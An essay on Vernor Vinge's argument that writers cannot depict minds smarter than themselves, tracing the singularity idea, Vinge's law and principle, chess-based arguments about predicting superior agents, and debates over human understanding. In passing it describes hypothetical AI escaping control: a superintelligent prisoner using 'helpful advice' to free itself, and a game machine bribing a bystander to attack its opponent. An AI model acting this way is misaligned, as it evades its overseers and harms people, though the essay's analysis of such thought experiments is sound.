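# Writing Minds Smarter Than Their Author: Vinge's Argument and Depictions of Superintelligence

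## Campbell's rejection letter and Vinge's argument

Vernor Vinge argued that a human writer cannot portray a mind much more intelligent than the writer's own, and that people cannot foresee a future in which such minds are in charge. Vinge was an American science fiction novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. He won five Hugo Awards, and outside fiction he is best known for the idea of a technological singularity. He traced his argument to a 1960s letter in which John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, rejected one of his stories.

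### The chimpanzee and the rejected story

In 1962, in his last year of high school, Vinge set out to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he reasoned that memory is the retrieval of information, so hardware that retrieves information should be able to augment human reason. In the plot, the amplifier was to be tested on chimpanzees before anyone tried it on the human hero. His younger sister listened to the outline and told him that it sounded pretty dull, apart from the chimpanzee. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story first and put off the man's, which he thought was the important one. Campbell bought the chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!", and it appeared in *Analog* in March 1966.

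Its hero, Norman Simmons, is a chimpanzee whose brain works together with an advanced optical computer. The engineers had to connect that computer to the one holding the US government's files in order to program it, and apparently nobody disconnected them afterwards. In about six weeks Norman retrieves nearly 10^15 bits, which is everything on record. He escapes from an underground laboratory by looking up the secret door codes, and he tries to fly a light aircraft by recalling the manual. He also skips his homework to read adventure stories, and the mathematician in charge of him judges him to be as emotionally mature as a nine-year-old. When he calls up the wrong memory, his mind fills with paragraphs of cryptography and he screams.

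Norman was therefore a manageable character to write. According to a review of the collection in the science fiction magazine Reactor, the link raises him to human levels of intelligence. Only his knowledge exceeds a human's, and a teenager could depict that by inventing passages from manuals and secret reports. The man in the postponed story would have started with human intelligence and become smarter. *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) contrasts Vinge's aim of imagining what it would be like for a human to think better with earlier cyborg fiction, in which machinery gave people stronger bodies or made them doubt who they were.

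Vinge never wrote that story, but he once tried something similar. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told the anecdote about twenty years later, in his commentary on "Bookworm, Run!" in the collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), and quoted only those two sentences. In them, Campbell doesn't explain why no one could write the story, and the reasons attributed to Vinge are Vinge's own.

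Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage or write about them as children, in disguise or senile. He also drew a much larger conclusion. While extrapolating a technology in the usual manner of science fiction, he had found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He thought writers face the same problem whenever they consider the creation of intelligences greater than their own, and that human history would also reach a point where extrapolation stops working and people need new models. The best a writer can do, he thought, is get close to that point. He compared the gap to the one between a bright man like Mark Twain, who could have predicted television, and a dog, which could never make that sort of extrapolation.

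### From fiction to forecasting

By 1987 Vinge had been making the larger claim for five years. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he dated his first use of "singularity" to a 1982 conference on artificial intelligence, where he shared a panel with the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the novelists Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan. He told the audience that human-level AI would shake the world, but that whatever followed superhuman AI would be "fundamentally unintelligible". He took the word from physics. In general relativity an observer can get only a few types of information out of a black hole, and Vinge saw a social counterpart in the arrival of superior minds.

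The idea reached print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", and the *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction lists it as the earliest known use of the word in this sense. Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then pass "far beyond our understanding". He argued that this ruled out any realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future. Anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, so that the world would stay intelligible. For Vinge, the difficulty came from the arrival of superior minds rather than from distance in time, so a catastrophe that delayed them would give the novelist more future to use.

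Ten years later he set out the whole argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for the VISION-21 symposium in Ohio. NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored the symposium, and NASA published the paper in the proceedings (Conference Publication 10129).

Vinge argued that technology will produce minds of greater than human intelligence. He listed four routes: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that wake up together with their users, computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.

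Once those minds do the inventing, progress will speed up, and they will create still more intelligent minds at still shorter intervals. Vinge drew on the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 had defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

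Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, which is slow. Humans can run "what if" cases in their heads and solve many of the same problems thousands of times faster. By Vinge's analogy, minds that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would be as different from humans as humans are from the lower animals. The last step in his argument is that the models people had built for the older world would no longer apply, and he called the point at which they fail the singularity.

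Vinge thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out specifically what a technology will do, had perhaps been the first to feel this. He reported that more and more of them met "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it soon, and even an empire confined to one solar system seemed to belong to a time after humans. This testimony from within the profession supports the view that capable writers found the future hard to imagine, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody can imagine it.

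Vinge also predicted that the technical means would exist within thirty years, that is, by 2023. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and the later date has not yet passed.

Vinge's wording varied over the years. His strongest statement came in a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, where he called things "completely unknowable beyond that point". He was milder in "Group Minds", a 2012 lecture at Singularity University. He said science fiction writers were the first career group affected by the singularity, "whether or not the Singularity actually happens". Many of their readers think it likely, he argued, so an author who offers a realistic future without one is in trouble with those readers. An author who includes it finds the years afterwards hard to write, because the "top players" are superhumanly intelligent and normal humans can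 no longer understand a lot of what goes on. The pressure from readers would persist even if Vinge's forecast were wrong, because it comes from what they believe, but the difficulty of writing the years afterwards depends on the forecast itself.

### Fast minds and better minds

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. This definition doesn't specify how it exceeds them, and Vinge saw in 1993 that this matters. He asked his audience to imagine being confined to a house, with limited access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Over some years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. Vinge called a mind that thinks as a human does, only much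 faster, weakly superhuman. The usual term now is speed superintelligence.

Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean thinking that is better than human thinking and not merely faster, which corresponds to quality superintelligence. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He expected it would not, unless somebody rewired the dog's mind first. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak version, in which the mind is only faster, though he believed the best guesses about the world after the singularity would have to come from thinking about the strong one.

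How much becomes unknowable depends heavily on whether the new minds are merely faster than ours or of a different quality. In the Lightspeed interview, Vinge used Twain as an example again and compared him with a goldfish. If a time machine brought Twain to the twenty-first century, he could understand the modern world within a day or two if somebody explained it to him, but nobody could explain it to the goldfish. A world built by merely faster minds might well leave people in Twain's position, surprised by everything but able to catch up if someone explained it. Only minds of a different quality would leave them in the goldfish's position. In 1987 Vinge had used Twain as an example of someone who could have predicted television, whereas in the interview Twain only has to understand the present once he sees it. Predicting something is much harder than following an explanation of it, so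 people may still be able to understand a future that nobody can predict.

Vinge also qualified his claim that the new world would be unintelligible. A friend of his in robotics objected that it would make perfect sense to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", which the friend intended to do. Vinge agreed that people who had amplified their own minds would understand what was going on, but said that unamplified people, "the likes of you and me", would not.

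This report uses "singularity" in Vinge's sense, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and extrapolation from the past stops working. Vinge found the word in a remark that the mathematician Stan Ulam attributed to his colleague John von Neumann, about technology accelerating towards some "essential singularity" in history. Vinge took von Neumann to mean normal progress that had become very fast, but he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Other people soon blurred the difference. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 story in which a character explains Vinge's singularity as a time when the rate of change overwhelms everyone, without mentioning superior minds.

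### Three claims under one name

People who cite Vinge on this subject may mean any of three claims. The first is that an author cannot reproduce a smarter mind's thinking, meaning the considerations it weighs and the order in which it weighs them. The second is that an author cannot work out what such a mind would do, even if the story shows it only from outside. The third is that an author cannot describe the society and technology that such minds would bring about.

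The claim about thoughts can be true when the claim about actions is false. A newspaper reporter can copy a grandmaster's moves without being able to reconstruct the reasoning behind them. An author who invents a superior mind has nobody to copy from, so in fiction the two claims tend to be both true or both false.

Vinge needed more premises to get from a character no author can write to a world no author can describe: that the superior minds are in charge, that they set the pace of progress, and that they go on to make minds superior to themselves. Without such premises, a detective may be cleverer than the novelist who created him and still live in a London the novelist can describe in detail, since one clever man with no special power leaves the city much as it was. The 1993 paper supplies these premises, but Campbell's letter, as far as Vinge quoted it, does not. A world can also be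 unpredictable without containing a superior mind, as von Neumann's version shows.

In the *Omni* column, Vinge made only the claim about the world. The passage on the singularity has no character in it, and the writer's difficulty is with the setting. The 1987 commentary mixes this claim with the one about writing a superhuman character. It begins with one amplified man whom nobody can write. Vinge advises keeping the superman offstage or making him a child, disguised, or senile. Each option spares the author from showing him at full power, which suggests that Vinge thought the superman's actions were hard to supply as well as his thoughts. A few lines later, Vinge has human history reaching its singularity, with little besides Twain and the dog to connect the two ideas.

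Vinge's 1993 paper is again mainly about the world. On the thoughts of superhuman minds, he said only that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. His example of the prisoner concerns actions. Vinge could not say what the "helpful advice" would be, but he had little doubt that it would work. He also did not treat the future as completely opaque. Later in the same paper he sketched minds that communicate far faster than speech, and selves that can be copied, merged, enlarged or shrunk to suit a problem. So some general features of the future could be foreseen, and what stayed hidden was mostly the detail. His 2012 lecture fits this more modest reading, since he said there that a lot would be beyond normal humans, not that everything would.

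The version of Vinge's argument that fiction writers quote most is Vinge's law, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who also writes fiction, phrased as "Characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors." He reasons that an author who knew how such a character would think would already have to be that smart. The law is about a character's thoughts, and "significantly" allows for a character slightly smarter than the author. Yudkowsky has a separate principle about actions, which he supports with an argument from chess. The law does not cover Vinge's claim about the world, which he made in print first and returned to most often. A novelist can therefore accept the law and still think that the future can be described.

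## Why an author cannot work out a smarter character's choices

Vinge's principle, a companion to Vinge's law, is about what a smarter agent does rather than what a character thinks. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. Arbital is an online reference work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and Yudkowsky wrote part of it. The usual argument for the principle comes from chess. In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov. He had won their previous match 4–2 a year earlier, according to Arbital's *Deep Blue*.

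### The argument from Deep Blue

Take an amateur who tries to predict, in his head, what Deep Blue will play. The argument runs as follows:

1. Deep Blue plays chess better than the amateur does.
2. Anyone who can predict Deep Blue's move in a position can make that move himself.
3. A player who makes Deep Blue's move in every position plays as well as Deep Blue.
4. So an amateur who could predict every move would play as well as Deep Blue.
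5. The amateur plays worse than Deep Blue, so he cannot predict every move.

Deep Blue's programmers likewise could not foresee its moves, because they had written a program that played better than they did.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extends the argument to all decisions. He reasons that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The step from predicting a decision to making it is weaker here than in chess, where anyone who can predict a move can also play it. A person might foresee that a fast machine will read ten million documents in a morning and still be unable to do so. The general proof works best for choices that anyone could carry out once told what they are.

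The argument also leaves room for partial prediction. The amateur can't predict every move, but he can predict many, because some are obvious recaptures and others are forced. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction remains possible, and denies only that people can predict "precisely and consistently". An observer should fail more often the further the program outclasses him. Kasparov was close to Deep Blue's level, and Boyd, in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, asks whether the machine outmatched him in 1997 or was just lucky. Kasparov could presumably have guessed far more of its moves than an amateur could.

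A reader's comment on Arbital's entry raises a different objection, that somebody could work through all of Deep Blue's computations on paper and so predict its exact moves. That person would also play as well as Deep Blue while following the procedure, so it would still be true that anyone who can predict its moves can play as well as it does. But Deep Blue would then be better only in the sense of being far faster, since an amateur with unlimited time could match it. The commenter concludes that the principle applies to such programs only under time constraints. Similarly, a human could in principle predict a speed superintelligence by thinking for long enough. Extra time may not help against a quality superintelligence unless the human has its procedure and can follow it mechanically, and an author inventing such a mind has no such procedure.

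### Confidence in the result without the moves

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew that it chose moves in order to win, so they could predict the outcome of a game better than the moves that would lead to it. Arbital's entry *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind, in which observers become less sure of an agent's exact actions and more sure of the final outcome as the agent becomes more intelligent. The entry explicitly rejects the view that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves.

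In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they'll arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the streets and plans well enough to get there.

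One commenter on the post saw nothing special in this. Nobody who sets a thermostat to 20°C can say when it will switch the heating on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but the temperature is easy to predict. The comparison does show that a system needs very little intelligence to reach a predictable outcome by an unpredictable path. But the thermostat is hard to predict only because we lack information. Someone who could see the weather could work out what it would do, and a passenger with a map could follow the driver's reasoning. The amateur already sees the whole chessboard and still doesn't know what Deep Blue will play.

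An example with assumed ratings shows how much the two kinds of confidence can differ. Chess organisations rate players with the Elo system, which converts a difference in ratings into an expected score, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. If d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)). Suppose a human champion is rated 2800 and a program 3600 on the same scale. For the program, d is −800, so its expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, and the champion's is about 0.01.

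Suppose an observer guesses each of the program's moves just before it plays, with a probability of 0.5 of being right each time, and that the guesses are independent. The probability of getting all of them right over 40 moves is 0.5^40, or about one in a trillion, even though he is nearly certain who will win. At 90 per cent accuracy he would foresee the whole game about 1.5 per cent of the time, and he would need about 98 per cent accuracy on each move to have an even chance. Real guesses aren't independent, because someone who has understood a position may get several moves in a row right, so these figures only illustrate how much harder it is to predict the moves than the winner.

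If the program's rating rose to 4000, its expected score would rise to about 0.999, but the observer's guesses would hardly improve and would probably get worse.

### RandomBlue

Someone's predictions of a chess player's moves need not imply their prediction of the result, as Yudkowsky's guesses about Kasparov show. When he tries to predict a move by Kasparov, he can only look for the best move he can find, and he would do the same for "Mr. G", a mere grandmaster. His move predictions for the two men are therefore identical in every position, and his belief that Kasparov is the better player appears only in his forecast that Kasparov will win.

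Arbital makes this clearer with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, the amateur assigns a probability to every legal move. These probabilities can be well calibrated, meaning that moves he rates at 5 per cent occur 5 per cent of the time, even if he knows almost nothing. If there are twenty legal moves, he can give each 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its move at random according to the amateur's probabilities. In any given position, he has the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

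A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose that in every position one legal move sacrifices a piece, and that the amateur gives it a 5 per cent chance of being played. Suppose also that the sacrifice is sound in one position out of twenty, and that Deep Blue plays it in exactly those positions. The amateur's forecasts are then perfectly calibrated. Over forty moves, Deep Blue and RandomBlue will each sacrifice about twice. Deep Blue's sacrifices all work. RandomBlue chooses at random, whether or not the sacrifice is sound, so nineteen out of twenty of its sacrifices just lose a piece, and it will avoid an unsound one for forty moves in only about one game in seven.

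The amateur should therefore react to the same surprising move in opposite ways. Deep Blue plays a move only if it estimates a higher chance of winning after that move than after any other legal move. If the amateur thought move x was best and Deep Blue plays z, which he had thought unlikely, he learns that Deep Blue rates z above x. Perhaps x was worse than he believed, but z also had to beat every other legal move, so it is more likely that z is much better than he realised. He raises his estimate of z and expects the rest of the game to go worse for him.

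If RandomBlue plays z, he learns only the result of a random draw. He had good reason to rate z low and has no new reason to change that rating, so he now expects to win sooner.

Yampolskiy suggests that Bayesian surprise, a measure of how much an observation changes someone's beliefs, could quantify an agent's unpredictability. It measures the size of the change but not its direction, so it could not by itself distinguish a move that raised the amateur's opinion of his opponent from one that lowered it.

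Professional Go players faced this problem in March 2016, when the program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky noted in comments for the Future of Life Institute that human professionals thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. They expected a strong player to build a visible lead in territory early, but AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its probability of winning, and a large early lead turned out not to be the best way to do that. The professionals had in effect mistaken its moves for RandomBlue's. AlphaGo won the match, which gave them reason to look at those moves again.

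The gap between the amateur's beliefs about moves and his beliefs about results exists because his reasoning is limited. The rules of chess determine which sacrifices are sound, but he can't work out all the consequences. A logically omniscient observer, who knows everything that follows from what he knows, would see which sacrifices work and would not need Deep Blue. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, standard Bayesian decision theory assumes logical omniscience, so it describes poorly how an agent can reason about a smarter one. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) addressed this problem, under the name Vingean reflection, in a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The available models cover only limited kinds of decision procedure, such as accepting any result above a threshold. So people understand informally how Deep Blue's programmers could trust it without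 knowing its moves, but they have no general theory of such trust.

### From predicting a player to inventing one

Deep Blue was a real program that would play a particular move in each position, whereas a fictional superintelligence has no moves until the author writes them. The author therefore has nothing to predict and only has to invent an action as good as the one such a mind would choose. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* treats Vinge's principle as the nonfictional form of the law about characters, but a proof that nobody can predict Deep Blue's exact move doesn't show that nobody can think of an equally good one.

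Inventing a strong move is certainly easier than predicting the program's exact move, since several moves in a position may be equally good. Suppose the observer's probability of naming the exact move is 0.5, as before, but his probability of finding one at least as strong is 0.8. His chance of finding such a move forty times in a row is about 1 in 7,500, which is roughly 150 million times better than his chance of predicting all forty but still hopeless. Over five moves, however, it is about one in three. A novel rarely shows forty decisions in enough detail for a reader to judge them, so an author who shows very few may be able to invent good enough ones.

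Applying the argument to fiction requires an extra premise, that an author without help can't reliably invent better actions than she could have chosen herself in the character's place. In chess this is nearly a truism, because anyone who could think up moves as good as Deep Blue's in one position after another would be playing at Deep Blue's level. The premise allows for a lucky idea, but not for a long run of them. It matters only if the actions have to be as good as the story claims. Making them look good to the reader is much easier.

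An author can sometimes copy a smarter character's choices instead of working them out. A novelist writing about a chess genius can copy the moves of a modern program, which plays better than any human. She can also improve a character's choices somewhat by spending months on a decision that the character makes in seconds, and by controlling the situation in which the character makes it. But to copy the choices of a character who outwits every government on Earth, she would need a source that is better than any human at outwitting governments. Such a source would already have the ability she wanted to imagine.

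An author might also try to get around this limit by checking plans instead of inventing them, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. An amateur who could never find a forced checkmate in five moves can usually confirm one that he is shown. An author could likewise collect many candidate plans and keep the good ones, but only if she can recognise them. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They might understand a scheme for running river water over nearby surfaces. But if somebody showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, without explaining it or running one, they wouldn't recognise it as a solution, because they wouldn't know the facts that make it work. An author in the same position would reject a working plan.

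An author who writes down what she imagines a superior mind would do is in RandomBlue's position, since both take actions from a weaker player's guesses, although she doesn't have to choose at random. If she always picks the action that seems best to her, the character plays about as well as she does and seems ordinary. People expect odd moves from a superior mind, so she may add some strange and bold actions to make the character seem superhuman, but she is no better than RandomBlue at telling which of them would work. Oddness is also weak evidence of intelligence. Yudkowsky notes that a program less competent than a human can still be unpredictable if it searches among options that humans find hard to handle.

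An author can have her character make choices as bad as RandomBlue's moves and still win like Deep Blue, because she decides how the plot turns out. A reader whose judgement is no better than hers may not notice, but someone who knows more about war or finance than she does may see that the plan should have failed. Nobody had arranged for AlphaGo to win, so its victory was evidence that its odd moves were good, but a fictional victory gives the reader no such evidence.

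### Where a smarter mind becomes predictable

The argument fails in games that people have mastered. Most adults who have played a few games of tic-tac-toe can play it perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge’s principle?* restricts the principle to "rich" domains. A domain is rich if it has too many possible strategies for people to find the best ones, as in chess, or if nobody knows enough about how it works to say which outcomes are achievable, as in geopolitics. Any field in which people keep discovering better strategies is rich by this test, and that includes most of what a novelist would want a superior mind to be good at.

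Even in a simple game, an author can predict a smarter player's choices only if the player can't act outside the game. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe machine that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. The machine is then acting in the real world, where nobody knows the perfect strategy.

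Knowing a smarter mind's goals also makes it more predictable, though this mostly helps with predicting outcomes. An author who has given her character a clear goal and plenty of power can reasonably state that it succeeds, even if she can't supply the plan. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who applied this reasoning to Vinge's claim about the world. Bostrom argued that people might predict a good deal about life after the singularity by asking what values the creators of the first superintelligence will hold, since it could reshape the world to fit those values. His forecast assumes that the creators succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. An observer who doesn't know a mind's goal, as with a truly alien one, can predict very little from the assumption that it will get what it wants.

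Physical law may narrow the possibilities further. Yampolskiy reports the argument that chemists understand their subject well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. The counterargument is that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth would be able to do, and it would be surprising if the present generation were the first to have all the true laws. An author can probably assume that a smarter character could not make gold this way, but she is much less safe assuming she knows the limits of persuasion, because human psychology is far less well understood than chemistry.

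Agents with very different final goals will tend to seek many of the same things along the way, such as energy. This is called instrumental convergence, and it means an observer may be surer of what an agent will do than of why. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. People who found metal pipes in it could guess that the builders had wanted something hard that would keep its shape, and they could recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to move electrical energy. An author can therefore show a superior mind gathering energy and materials without knowing what it wants them for, but she still can't work out its cleverest way of getting them.

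How much anyone can predict also depends on how much detail they ask for. Finney, Hanson and colleagues debated Vinge's ideas on the Extropians email list in September 1998, and Hal Finney discussed the common comparison of humans facing posthumans to insects facing humans. He pointed out that butterflies predict some human behaviour by treating people as large animals to avoid, which is often correct. Fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside people without understanding what people think about. Humans might likewise get some simple facts about posthumans right. Two months earlier, Hanson had written in *Re: The Singularity* that there is "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. Vinge's own wording in the September debate was moderate. He wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable"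 than those of the past.

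## Could readers follow a smarter mind if its thoughts were shown?

Even if no author can invent a superior mind's thoughts, readers might understand them if they saw them written down. Hardly anyone could have discovered general relativity, but physics students learn it every year. Vinge's law concerns only invention, so it leaves open whether some thoughts are also beyond human understanding.

Campbell's two sentences to Vinge could mean that humans can't understand a superhuman mind's thoughts, or only that they can't invent them. *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, a 2005 entry in an online notebook, takes Campbell to have believed that nobody can describe superhuman mental processes in terms humans comprehend. It compares the difficulty to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's question about what it is like to be a bat. It also suggests that Campbell may only have meant that Vinge couldn't sell him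 the story. If humans can't understand such thoughts, even a superintelligence that wrote its own autobiography could not make its thinking understood. If the difficulty lies only in invention, people could learn from the autobiography, although none of them could have written it.

### A gap of kind

Vinge thought a dog would gain no human insight from a thousand years of high-speed thinking, and this comparison supports the more pessimistic view. If a superintelligence is to people as people are to dogs, they wouldn't understand it however long it explained itself. The comparison has some force because people really can't teach a dog what a mortgage is, however patient they are. Anyone who denies that a similar gap could exist above humans has to explain why the gap between dogs and humans would be the last one.

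A dog may fail to follow an explanation because it can't take part in one. It can't ask what a word means, or write down an intermediate result and come back to it the next day. People can do both. If that is the reason the dog fails, its failure tells us little about how people would fare with a mind smarter than their own.

In *Archaeologies of the Future* (2005), the literary critic Fredric Jameson finds a more radical position, which he calls the "unknowability thesis", in the novels of the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. In Lem's *Solaris* (1961), scientists have spent more than a century studying an ocean that covers a distant planet and appears to be a single sentient being. It forms enormous temporary structures, which they can classify but not explain. After they bombard it with X-rays, human figures from their own memories appear on the research station. The scientists become convinced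 that the ocean produced these visitors, but they can't tell whether it is torturing them, experimenting on them or clumsily trying to make them happy. Each of those guesses attributes a human motive to it. Jameson concludes that people who think they are in contact with something radically different are "merely looking in a mirror".

The argument is that people can interpret another mind only with human concepts, which come from human bodies and circumstances. To do without those concepts, they would have to stop thinking as humans, which would leave no one to do the interpreting. Jameson also draws on the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico, who held that people can truly understand only what they themselves have made. This principle distinguishes the ocean from the enemy in Lem's *The Invincible* (1964), a swarm of tiny crystals that defeats a starship's most powerful weapon. The crystals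 descend from machines that an extinct species built, so the crew can reconstruct a plausible history for them. The crew also works out that brainwaves provoke the swarm, and one man survives an encounter by disguising his.

Lem's ocean is incomprehensible because Lem wrote it that way, so the novel can illustrate the thesis but can't be evidence for it. The ocean is also a poor model of a superintelligence. It is hard to understand because it has no body, society or situation like a human one, and it might not be especially clever. Jameson himself considers the possibility that it is an imperfect or sick god. Vinge's man with a computer linked to his brain would share a language, a human childhood and most of his motives with readers, however far his reasoning went beyond theirs. In *Stanisław Lem and the Question of Aliens* (2023), Jameson again takes the theme to be that people could never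 understand or communicate with alien life. That claim is about difference and is not directly about greater intelligence.

### A very large notebook

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that human understanding has no upper limit of this sort. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch's reply, reproduced in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, is that if human brains fall short only in speed and memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have done for centuries with pencil and paper. If brains fall short in some way that no automation could remedy, part of the world has no explanation. Deutsch regards that claim as an appeal to the supernatural, no better than believing in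 Persephone and the other Greek gods.

Deutsch also guesses that every AI would be a person, by which he means a general-purpose explainer. If so, quality superintelligence is impossible, and any mind could surpass a human only in speed and memory.

The second half of Deutsch's dilemma is weaker. He infers that something humans could not understand has no explanation, but it might have a good explanation that only a larger mind can hold. Such an explanation need not be arbitrary in the way a myth is. To rule it out, Deutsch needs his further claim that humans can understand anything that anyone can, which is the point in dispute.

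The science fiction novelist Greg Egan reaches a similar conclusion from computing. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he cites Turing completeness, the principle that a computer able to perform a few basic operations can run any calculation that any other computer can, with enough time and memory. He says his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac did, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. Egan suspects that minds are broadly similar. If people met aliens with a billion-year head start, he says, the aliens would know a great deal more, but people could come to understand it "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

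Readers would not have time to follow all the thoughts of a much faster mind. At Vinge's ratio of a million to one, a person would need about 2,700 years without sleep to go step by step through one day of a speed superintelligence's thinking. In practice people would have to rely on summaries, which might leave out the step that mattered. One participant in the online discussion *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible* reads Egan as accepting that fast machines would defeat people, and that people would be the machines' equals only if somebody slowed them down.

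Readers of the interview and of Deutsch's passage raised a more basic objection, that working through a calculation isn't the same as understanding it. One says that, given unlimited time and paper, he could compute a huge function by hand and still have nothing to say to himself about the result. Another imagines teaching the rules of Boolean logic to his kindergarten self. The child could have learned to manipulate the symbols without knowing why, but he couldn't have worked out a rule again if he forgot it. Both are versions of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions.

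Another reader points out that the chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka run on the same hardware, although Rybka is about 400 Elo points stronger. By the rating formula, that difference gives Rybka an expected score of about 0.91. Two minds might likewise both be universal machines and still differ enormously in ability because they run different programs. A further objection is that a person has to hold several parts of a complicated relationship in working memory at once to grasp it. A notebook can store the parts, but it doesn't increase how many of them a person can think about together.

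The best reply to the point about working memory is that people keep packing complicated ideas into single concepts. A beginner looking at a chess position sees some thirty separate pieces, whereas an experienced player sees a weakened king and an attack on one side of the board. A student who has mastered the derivative can use it in a harder idea without reviewing its definition. The disagreement is over whether a human could learn every idea a superintelligence could have by taking it in small pieces, one at a time, and then seeing how they fit together. Nobody has proved that this is always possible, as Deutsch's argument requires, or that it sometimes isn't, as the dog comparison requires.

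### Ideas that are easier to check than to find

A reader may not need to match the superior mind, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Take the problem of finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051. Anyone who tries the prime numbers in order has to rule out 22 of them before reaching 83, but a reader who sees the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still do the multiplication quickly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have answers that are quick to check and slow to find, although nobody has proved it.

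A text from a superhuman source could therefore be readable even if no human could have devised it, roughly as a physics student can follow Einstein's work without being able to originate it.

A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone thought of it, because each line has to follow from earlier lines. A proof assistant, such as the program Lean, can do the checking mechanically if somebody writes the proof in its formal language. The check works equally well whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. But people still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they wanted to prove.

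A mathematician can also know that a proof is correct and still not understand why the theorem is true. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring countries must differ, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians found the proof unsatisfying because nobody could take in the whole argument. If an AI system produced a correct proof of ten million lines, readers could likewise be certain of the result, and of any line they checked, without being able to explain the idea behind it.

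Being certain that a character's plan works isn't worth much to a reader of fiction who doesn't understand why. Someone who wants to follow the character's thinking wants to grasp the idea behind the plan, and perhaps be able to use it elsewhere. Whether people can learn that much from a superhuman mind is partly an empirical question, and board games have provided some evidence.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

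In the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move surprised both Lee and the commentators. According to Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, people still discuss it as an example of superhuman knowledge. Strong players didn't expect the move, but they may still have been able to understand it afterwards. To find out, somebody has to measure what people learn.

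Schut and colleagues tested this in chess with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. They looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

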